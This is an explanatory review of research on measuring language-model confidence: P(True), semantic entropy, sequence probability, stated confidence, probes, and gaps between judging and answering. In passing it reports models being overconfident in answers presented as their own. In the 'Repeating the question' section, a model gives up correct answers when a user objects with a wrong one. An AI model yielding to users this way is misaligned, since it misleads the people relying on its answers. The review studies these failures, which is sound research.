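Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, grade-school maths problems with written working, short Python programs and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Their four models had between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration, bringing the scores closer to the real frequencies of correct answers. It didn't make the models much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

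Showing the model several of its own answers also helped. In one example, the prompt contains a question about who was the third president of the United States, followed by five sampled answers labelled as brainstormed ideas: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The model then has to judge whether the proposed answer, James Monroe, is true or false. This format improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with maths solutions and programs. One reason may be that it's easy to see that Jefferson came up twice, but much harder to see that two long programs do the same thing.

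Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers as a whole, and this gap grew with model size. Brier scores are harder to interpret. A small model that writes a correct program 2% of the time can get a score of about 0.02 by giving every program a P(True) of 0.02, even if it can't distinguish working programs from broken ones. Kadavath and colleagues point out that this is why Brier scores did not fall with model size on the programming test.

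They also found that models of every size could more easily separate right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A good result for P(True) can therefore mean that the model judges answers well or that the mistakes were easy to spot.

### Estimating confidence before there is an answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone, whereas P(True) is measured for a specific answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" into the training data, so the ideal prediction was two-thirds. They added a small output layer to make this prediction and trained it together with the rest of the model.

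P(IK) can help decide whether to answer, but it gives every answer to a question the same score. If half of a model's answers are Jefferson and half are Monroe, P(IK) should be 0.5 for both. P(True) could in principle be high for Jefferson and low for Monroe.

These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks in the table:

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
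|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia ranked right arithmetic answers above wrong ones surprisingly well. Its probabilities were much less accurate, and adding arithmetic to the training reduced the Brier score, where lower is better, by almost four-fifths. On LAMBADA, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything, so its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

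Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that the models were somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that helped with the question.

A high P(IK) doesn't always mean the model knows the answer, because P(IK) is trained on how often the model's sampled answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues give the example, which they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would answer correctly about three-quarters of the time.

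### The rival measures

Sequence probability, with or without the correction for length, requires the least extra computation of the alternatives to P(True). It adds almost none because the model already computes the token probabilities while writing the answer, but it still depends on how the answer is worded.

Semantic entropy deals with wording by grouping answers that mean the same:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Suppose six answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" are "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris", "Rome", "It's Rome" and "Berlin".
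2. Compare the answers in pairs with a natural language inference model, and group them when they support each other. This gives one group each for Paris, Rome and Berlin.
3. Work out each group's share. By simple counting, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Some versions weight each answer by its sequence probability instead.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, which is 1.46 bits here. Without the grouping, six different strings would give 2.58 bits.

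Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary, so two different answers, such as Paris and Berlin, would get the same score. Low entropy also doesn't show that an answer is correct. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

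For stated confidence, the researcher asks the model how sure it is and uses its answer, such as 80%, as the score. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't provide token probabilities. But it relies on the model giving a sensible number, and several groups have found that models tend to give numbers that are too high.

### Results on short factual questions

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, compared 15 measures on six models. Each model gave its most likely answer to 9,960 trivia questions, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. For semantic entropy and similar measures, the model also wrote five extra answers. The AUROCs include:

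| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.533 | 0.826 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.587 | 0.839 | 0.872 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.640 | 0.823 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.739 | 0.832 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.832 | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.881 |

P(True) was close to guessing for Llama 2 but better than semantic entropy for the largest Qwen model. The other two measures' performance hardly changed across models. This makes sense if judging an answer is a separate skill that the older models lacked, while any model's probabilities contain some information about its mistakes.

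P(True) beat semantic entropy in only one of 18 comparisons, and it lost on two other sets of factual questions for every model. It also lost to length-corrected sequence probability in 17 of the 18. This is awkward for P(True), because one reason to use it was that competition between wordings makes sequence probability unreliable.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much this competition matters. Their method adds up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", at each step of the answer and multiplies the totals. Compared with the plain product of token probabilities, this raised AUROC for the largest Qwen model from 0.882 to 0.900 on trivia and from 0.748 to 0.798 on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users. Competition between wordings does make right and wrong answers harder to separate, but for short answers much of the problem can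 be fixed without asking the model a true/false question.

P(True) does run faster than semantic entropy. With the largest model, it added about 111 seconds to the whole trivia test, while semantic entropy added about 1,450 seconds, most of it spent on the extra answers. Sequence probability added less than a second.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, included stated confidence in a similar comparison of 16 measures. These are some of their AUROCs on trivia:

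| Model | P(True) | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.650 | 0.577 | 0.699 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.858 | 0.731 | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.523 | 0.604 | 0.769 | 0.618 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.487 | 0.518 | 0.814 | 0.597 |

P(True) had the highest AUROC of all 16 measures for Qwen3 4B, but it was no better than guessing for the Llama model of almost the same size. It improved with model size in the Qwen family but not in the Llama family, so a large model doesn't guarantee that P(True) will work.

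The low Llama scores may partly reflect the setup. Sequence probability also did badly there, although it reached 0.865 for an older Llama model in the token-clustering study. Different prompts or longer answers could explain the difference.

On programming, P(True) looks better than semantic entropy. Its AUROC was 0.703 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.636 for Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.531 and 0.471 for semantic entropy. A model trained to compare sentences probably can't tell whether two programs do the same thing, which would make semantic entropy's groups meaningless. But the test has only 164 problems, and each AUROC has a margin of four or five points.

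Ou and colleagues' results on grade-school maths are less useful. The models had to answer without written working, and most measures were scored on answers that were almost never right. The answers scored with P(True) seem to have been right much more often. As the least confident answers of Qwen3 4B are removed step by step, the average accuracy of the rest is 38% for P(True) but only about 4% for semantic entropy. The two measures differ far too little in ranking ability to explain that gap.

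Deg and EigV, which both measure agreement between sampled answers, performed best when averaged over seven metrics and all the open models. Sequence probability came next, ahead of P(True) and stated confidence. This ranking is open to some doubt because, on trivia, the paper lists the same Brier score of 0.1718 for Deg and EigV on both Llama models, which looks like a copying mistake.

### When the answer comes from a list

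Phalod tested P(True) on multiple-choice questions by having the models score the full text of each option instead of picking a letter. Each score was either the sum of the option's token log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the plain sequence probability, or their average, which is the logarithm of the length-corrected one. Phalod then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to one across the options.

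Confidence depends heavily on whether the sum or the average is used. Suppose two options have four tokens each, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.5 in one option and 0.2 in the other. The products are 0.0625 and 0.0016, so the sum gives the better option a confidence of 0.975. The average compares 0.5 with 0.2 and gives it 0.71. The average reduces the difference more when the options are longer, so it can rank questions partly by option length.

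Phalod let the average choose the answer, then asked the same model whether that answer was correct. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The AUROCs were:

| Model | ARC, average | ARC, P(True) | ARC, sum | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
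| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

The increase from 0.555 to 0.886 for Qwen2.5 7B is the most impressive result for P(True) in these comparisons, but the baseline was barely better than guessing. The average also chose the right option only 60% of the time. If it often chose options that the model would reject when asked directly, the mistakes would have been easy to catch, much as Kadavath and colleagues found with answers from smaller models.

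On TruthfulQA, P(True) did worse than the average for three of the five models and worse than the sum for all five. This may be because a model that has learned a misconception will choose it as an answer and then judge it true. But the two tests differ in other ways, and Phalod does not treat this explanation as proven.

TinyLlama's 0.363 means that its wrong answers usually got a higher P(True) than its right ones, which a general bias towards True can't explain.

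Prompt wording affected the results for some models. When Phalod changed the prompt's opening sentence to present the task as an audit, P(True) for Qwen2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. The change made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 7B.

The sum and P(True) are not always compared on the same answers, because the sum sometimes chooses a different option and Phalod scored it on its own choices. If we keep only the half of the ARC answers with the highest confidence, Qwen2.5 7B is wrong on 12.1% of them with P(True) and 14.8% with the sum. If we keep 80%, the sum does better, with an error rate of 23.5% compared with 27.1% for P(True). This is probably because the sum picks more right answers to begin with. Someone building a system may gain more from choosing answers by a better rule than from adding a true/false check to a poor one.

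### Are two outcomes too few?

The best results come from *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the true/false statement with a multiple-choice question. The method samples eight extra answers, groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and uses the groups as options. For a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, the options would be (A) Paris, (B) Rome, (C) Berlin and (D) none of the above. The model's confidence in Paris is the probability it gives to the letter A.

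This had a higher AUROC than P(True) for all seven models on both trivia and Natural Questions. Some of the trivia results were:

| Model | P(True) | Sampled answers as options, without grouping | Grouped answers as options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.832 | 0.903 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.890 | 0.874 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.886 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.737 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
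| Gemma 3 27B | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.924 |

The improvement is largest for the Gemma models, on which P(True) performed poorly despite their size. Qwen2.5 32B still reached an AUROC of 0.933 with two extra answers instead of eight. The method also did better on one-sentence summaries of news articles, where its AUROC for the same model was 0.797, compared with 0.709 for P(True) and 0.493 for plain sequence probability.

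The third column shows that differences in wording cause problems again. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" are separate options, the model splits its probability between them. On Natural Questions, this made the ungrouped version perform worse than P(True) for three of the seven models, including Qwen2.5 32B (AUROC of 0.741 versus 0.785).

Cao and colleagues argue that comparing different candidates brings out the model's ability to assess itself. That seems right, but their experiment doesn't quite establish that two outcomes are too few. They compared their method only with a P(True) prompt that showed a single answer, while their method both showed the model the alternatives and let it choose among them. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model its other answers but still asked a true/false question, and this helped with short answers. Separating the two effects would require showing a model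 the same grouped answers twice, once with a true/false question and once with a choice among them.

Some of the gain may also come from the number of options. If all nine answers agree, the options are that answer and "none of the above", so a model that spread its probability evenly would give the answer 0.5. If the nine answers fall into four groups, there are five options, and the same model would give each answer 0.2. Confidence would then fall as disagreement rose, even if the model's probabilities didn't depend on what the candidates said. Semantic entropy also uses this disagreement, and combining it with the model's own judgement is sensible, but a gain from doing so isn't evidence that the true/false judgement was the weak part.

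When the number of options varies between questions, uncertainty is harder to compare across tasks, which is part of the problem that true/false statements were meant to solve. The maximum entropy over the options depends on how many groups the sampling produced, so it can differ between questions. We can still read the score as the probability that one particular answer is right, and check whether it is calibrated.

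The order of the options had little effect for most models. The largest change was for Gemma 3 27B on Natural Questions, where reversing the order lowered AUROC from 0.821 to 0.797.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

Instead of prompting the model, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Cao and colleagues trained several on Qwen2.5 32B, using the activations near the end of each answer. One learned to predict whether the answer was right, using correctness labels. Another learned to predict the clustered self-assessment score, so it needed no reference answers. A third learned to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low.

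They trained on 70% of the trivia questions. On the remaining 30%, the probe trained on clustered self-assessment did about as well as the one trained on correct labels. On Natural Questions, which none of the probes was trained on, the self-assessment probe did substantially better. A probe trained on labels from one dataset may learn what mistakes look like in that dataset. Something similar happened when Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia.

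This doesn't show whether a probe beats P(True), because the direct comparison of probes doesn't include P(True). The same paper reports a Brier score of 0.117 for P(True) with this model on trivia, but that score covers all the questions, while the probes were tested only on the held-out ones. A probe also needs access to the model's activations and a set of training questions, whereas P(True) needs only a prompt and the probabilities of two words.

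### Larger and closed models

All the models in the 2026 comparisons above have at most 32 billion parameters, except DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger. Ou and colleagues accessed it through its developer's service and tested P(True) and the other 15 measures on it too. On average, the measures worked better for DeepSeek-V3 than for the small Qwen and Llama models on trivia and maths, but worse on programming. Commercial services often don't provide token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues tested five leading commercial models by sampling instead.

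Wang and colleagues use another language model to group the answers by meaning, and take the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. On average, this share overestimates how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In ten samples, one answer will usually come up more than five times by chance, and the larger share will average about 62%. They correct this by choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring its share in another, which gives 50% on average in this example.

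On three difficult benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, sampling had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for most model-benchmark pairs. So when a model's probabilities are hidden, sampling is probably better than asking for a percentage, if generating the extra answers is practical. It is still unclear how well P(True) would work on these models. The improvement within the Qwen family suggests that it might do well, but the result for Gemma 3 27B is a reason not to assume so.

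### What AUROC leaves out

A measure can rank answers well and still give misleading probabilities. In an extreme case from the study by Ou and colleagues, P(True) had the best AUROC on trivia for Qwen3 4B, 0.858, but its expected calibration error was 0.535. Its Brier score was 0.485, almost twice the score for answering 0.5 every time. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.731 but the lowest calibration error, 0.20. Phalod found a similar conflict for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, where P(True) raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667 but also raised calibration error from 0.123 to 0.351.

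It can also go the other way. These are the results of Cao and colleagues for Qwen2.5 14B on trivia:

| Measure | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.882 | 0.200 |
| P(True) | 0.868 | 0.140 |
| Clustered self-assessment | 0.936 | 0.092 |

Sequence probability ranks the answers slightly better than P(True) but is much less well calibrated. If a researcher has a few hundred answers from the same task marked right or wrong, they can recalibrate the scores and keep the ranking, so AUROC is the better guide to which measure to use. If they have no marked answers, the raw scores need to be well calibrated already.

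AUROC also doesn't show whether scores from two tasks are comparable, because it is usually computed within one dataset. Suppose a model's right answers in history get a P(True) of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.7, while in chemistry the right answers get 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.3. AUROC is a perfect 1 in each subject. But it falls to 0.75 when equal numbers of all four kinds are mixed, because the wrong history answers rank above the right chemistry answers. A cutoff of 0.6 would accept every history answer and reject every chemistry answer.

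P(IK) had this problem on LAMBADA after training on trivia. Its scores were low more because the task had changed than because the questions were hard, so a cutoff chosen on trivia would have rejected many LAMBADA questions that the model could answer.

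## Tests of whether a model's judging agrees with its answering

Researchers who convert a question into a true/false statement usually want to measure how uncertain a model is about the original question. P(True) can measure this only if judging an answer and producing one depend on the same belief. Suppose a model answers "Jefferson" in nine samples out of ten but gives Jefferson a P(True) of 0.5. Either one of these numbers misrepresents what the model knows, or a single number can't represent it.

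### Correlation between producing and accepting an answer

Researchers call this mismatch the generator-validator gap. The generator is the model when it answers a question, and the validator is the same model when it judges a proposed answer. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model accepts the answer it would give first. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, look at a whole range of candidates, including some that the model would rarely give. For a question q and a candidate a, they compute

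$$\ell_G = \log\frac{p(a \mid q)}{1 - p(a \mid q)}, \qquad \ell_V = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid q, a)}{P(\text{No} \mid q, a)}$$

Here ℓ_G is the log-odds of producing the candidate, measured on its first token only, and ℓ_V is the log-odds of accepting it. If the two rise and fall together across many questions and candidates, their correlation is close to 1, while a weak correlation means a large gap.

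The judgments and answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, can disagree in both directions. Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it outputs No when asked whether olives are fruit. It outputs Yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, although "mammal" is a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

The training method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-answer pairs at a time. The pair whose answer the model is more likely to produce should also get the higher probability of Yes. If that probability is P₁ for the likelier answer and P₂ for the other, the simplest version of the penalty is

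$$-\ln\frac{P_1}{P_1 + P_2}$$

Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.4 for the olives and 0.8 for the poodles. The penalty is 1.10, and swapping the two numbers would cut it to 0.41. Training therefore raises the probability for the olives and lowers it for the poodles, although poodles are mammals. "Mammal" is probably an unlikely continuation only because people say a poodle is a kind of dog.

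These results are for Gemma-2-2B. Mean reciprocal rank measures how well the model answers. It is 1 if the right answer is always the most likely and 0.5 if it is always the second most likely.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Reciprocal rank before | Reciprocal rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synonyms in context | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.18 | near 0 |
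| Last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Rodriguez and colleagues report that RankAlign closes the gap by 31.8% on average. This figure is the average of the four rises in the table, in points of correlation multiplied by 100 rather than a percentage. The tasks are not quite comparable, because the last two have only right answers as candidates. Including wrong answers raises the correlation whenever the model is good at both judging and answering. On the category task, the correlation is 0.76 over right and wrong answers together and 0.55 over right answers alone.

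Training improved agreement, but on trivia the trained model accepted only 40% of right answers, down from 64%, and became much worse at producing them. This loss isn't inevitable, since two Llama models lost little of their ability to answer on the last two tasks. But agreement can rise because a model has become worse at both judging and answering, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that P(True) has become more informative.

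### When several valid answers compete

Three of the same researchers later revised the definition in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a model's judging and answering scores shouldn't always match, even if the model is perfectly consistent. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, so a model should accept both as correct, but it should say "heart attack" far more often. Similarly, helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked to name one should say helium more often.

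Their definition starts with an imaginary model that assigns a probability to every possible list of valid answers. The model's judging is consistent if the probability that it accepts a candidate equals the total probability of the lists containing that candidate. Its answering is consistent if it picks a list according to those probabilities, treats that list as correct, and gives an answer from it, possibly favouring some answers over others.

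For such a model, they prove that

$$\frac{p_V}{1 - p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \times r$$

where p_V is the probability of accepting an answer, p_G the probability of producing it, and p_G′ the probability of producing it when someone asks for a *wrong* answer. The factor r compares how readily the model uses the answer in the two cases. It is 1 if the model is as likely to pick the answer when it wants a wrong one, and believes this one is wrong, as when it wants a right one and believes this one is right.

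Suppose the model is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas and 90% sure about xenon. Whenever either gas fits the request, it picks helium half the time and xenon 2% of the time:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 9 |
| Xenon | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 9 |

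The model generates "helium" 25 times as often as "xenon", but dividing by p_G′ removes the effect of how common each answer is and gives a ratio of 9 for both. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.9, which is the model's confidence in each gas.

Real models don't have such tidy lists of beliefs, and nobody can observe r, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as 1. They try two corrections to the log-probability of an answer. One subtracts its log-probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. The other subtracts its log-probability without any question, much like the correction that Holtzman and colleagues used for rare wordings. The correlations with the judgements, before any training, were:

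| Task | No correction | Using a request for a wrong answer | Using no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Python functions | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Examples of a category | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Five of the six correlations rose after the correction, so part of the apparent gap between judging and answering came from comparing how common an answer is with whether it is right. On the programming test, subtracting the answer's log-probability without a question lowered the correlation.

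Their training method, FLORA, changes the model's answering to fit its judging, which is the reverse of RankAlign. It corrects for how common each answer is and also uses some answers marked right or wrong. On the programming test, it raised the correlation to 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, without making the judging worse. On the category task, it did about as well as RankAlign. However, these tests rank fixed lists of answers and don't show that the model's first answer improves. The instruction test also had only 20 held-out prompts.

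### Recognising a fact before producing it

A gap can also arise because a fact appeared in training often enough for a model to recognise it but not often enough for the model to recall it. Nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, one of which is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact, all written as statements. They then tested whether the models could name the cure, accept the right cure and reject a wrong one.

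All eight models learned to judge before they learned to answer. With too little exposure, a model could do neither. With more exposure, it judged well above chance, but nearly all its answers were still wrong. With enough exposure, it did both well and the gap between the two abilities usually closed, although the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts its training text, could fall steadily across all these stages, so the gap could not be detected from it.

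Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to judge declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. In another test, they rewrote every training sentence to give a fact a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. This is a problem for P(True) because such a model would consistently produce the new answer while giving high scores to two answers that can't both be right. The new training text included no statement that the old answer was wrong, and most real news about a change doesn't include one either.

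Commercial models showed a similar pattern with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its judgements were therefore 84% accurate on average, but comparing this with 50% exaggerates the gap, because guessing gets half of the judgements right and almost none of the scores. A model that could produce half the scores and guessed on the rest would judge 75% correctly. The remaining nine points suggest that GPT 5.4 recognises more scores than it can produce, but they could also come from partial knowledge, such as which team won, which is enough to reject some wrong scores.

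These tests count right and wrong verdicts, which the models gave after reasoning, so they don't measure P(True), but the same problem could still affect P(True). On a subject with little training data, a model might recognise answers fairly confidently but be unable to supply them.

### Who seems to have given the answer

Some disagreements between judging and answering can't come from a difference in knowledge, because the question and the candidate answer stay the same. For example, models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that presenting the answer as the model's own reply raised P(True) by an average of 15.8 percentage points across six open models on MMLU. The increase ranged from 7 points for the larger Qwen3 model to 31 for the smaller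 Gemma 3. For GPT-5.2, the increase was 7.6 points.

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own reply, including options it would never have chosen. The higher score therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the model must have had some reason to believe an answer it gave. The effect was especially clear for some wrong options, which got a confidence near zero when the user proposed them and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

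Moving the answer into the user's message is an easy way to improve calibration. It lowered the expected calibration error of P(True) by about 0.10 on average on MMLU, and it also helped on maths problems and on questions without visible options. If the models simply tried to please the user, one would expect the move to worsen calibration.

### The text around the answer

The answering side of the comparison has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the text before it. They then measured the length-corrected probability of the answer for five open models on four sets of questions:

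| Text before the answer | Average probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The prompt that originally produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The prompt that produced the answer asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. That stated probability had an AUROC of 0.70, which is higher than the AUROC of the answer's probability in one row and lower in the other. Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess, perhaps because a chat model given a bare question tends to begin with a full sentence.

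This study doesn't test P(True), but it is relevant to comparisons with it. If a researcher measures the probability of an answer after a bare question, a large gap between judging and answering may partly reflect how likely the model is to produce an answer in that format.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers and had the models state the probability that each was correct. Replacing an alternative accepted spelling of a correct trivia answer with the dataset's main spelling raised confidence by 0.11. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with a correct one raised it by only 0.06 across all four datasets. Wording can therefore affect confidence more than correctness does, even when the answer is in the input and no longer competes with its synonyms. The models also rated their own wrong answers 0.04 higher than another model's wrong answers, without being told whose they were. Some of a model's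 extra confidence in its own answers may therefore come from familiarity with the answer, regardless of who appears to have given it.

### Repeating the question or naming a rival

If P(True) reflects a stable belief, asking again shouldn't change it much, but new evidence should. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. After the model answered, the user sent one of four kinds of follow-up and the model answered again. These are the average changes in three measures of confidence:

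| User's follow-up | P(True) | Stated confidence | Sequence probability, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Objects and gives a wrong rival answer | −0.26 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 0.00 | −0.15 | +0.09 |

P(True) passes the first part of the test because it barely changed when the user repeated the question, while stated confidence fell and sequence probability rose. On four other models, repeating the question changed P(True) by at most 0.03.

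After a rival answer, P(True) fell most, by 0.85, on the 30 questions where the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The score seems to apply to the model's latest answer, since it rose when the user's correction turned a wrong answer into a right one. If so, the model often gave in to the user and then judged its new answer to be false. That would explain why P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones after the objection, with an AUROC of 0.86, while the AUROC of sequence probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63. But P(True) also fell by 0.17 on answers that were wrong both before and after, so a contradiction seems to lower the score in general too.

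The same experiments show that accepting a correction is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. The model corrected 57 of its mistakes when the user simply stated the right answer, but it also abandoned 77 right answers when the user stated a wrong one in the same way. If it could recognise the right answers, it should have accepted them more readily than the wrong ones.

### Do separately elicited probabilities fit together?

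In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for contradictions among a model's judgements, so they don't need to know which answers are right. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, nobody can construct a Dutch book against it.

They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

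| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two numbers should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. Someone who buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Moving each of the three numbers by the same amount as this profit would make them consistent, and any correction would have to move at least one of them by that much.

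Over 14 events per stock, the average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. To make a typical set of Mistral's probabilities consistent, at least one would have to move by about 20 percentage points. Chance variation wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Adding an irrelevant note, such as a user's uninformed gut feeling that the probability was 70%, could increase the inconsistency about tenfold.

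Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the inconsistency. This could mean that the model has a coherent forecast that separate questions don't elicit, or only that it makes numbers add up when they are in the same prompt. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not reflect real beliefs, and that a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. The more coherent models did tend to have better Brier scores, although those scores varied little.

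These models stated their probabilities as numbers, but P(True) also fails a simpler version of the test. In the study of attribution, the average total over four exclusive options was above 100% for every measure of confidence. For P(True), the total was probably about 135% when the user proposed the answers and 198% when they appeared as the model's own, since a 15.8-point rise on each option accounts for the difference. Rescaling would bring the total to 100% but wouldn't show which of the original probabilities was wrong.

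### Faulty measurement or hidden knowledge

The gap between judging and answering could be mostly measurement error. Changing the apparent author, the instruction or the spelling changes a score without adding relevant knowledge, and correcting for common answers removes part of the gap without any training. The gap could also mean that models contain knowledge that their answers don't show.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for hidden knowledge. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. They then measured how often each score ranked a right answer above a wrong one for the same question. P(True) did this more often than the probability of the answer for all three models and all four kinds of question. Because each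 comparison was between answers to the same question, a general bias towards True can't explain this result.

A better ranking can still leave P(True) of little use as a probability. One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine:

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | near 0 | 0.98 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.01 | 0.93 |
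| BMW (wrong) | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 9B accepts a correct answer that it would almost never produce, but it accepts the two incorrect BMW answers just as firmly, so its acceptance alone doesn't show hidden knowledge. A probe trained on the model's internal activations ranked both Volvo answers above every wrong one. In about 7% of all questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right, but the probe ranked the added reference answer first. Some of this could come from wording, since the added answer was the only candidate taken from the dataset, but wording seems unlikely to explain all of it.

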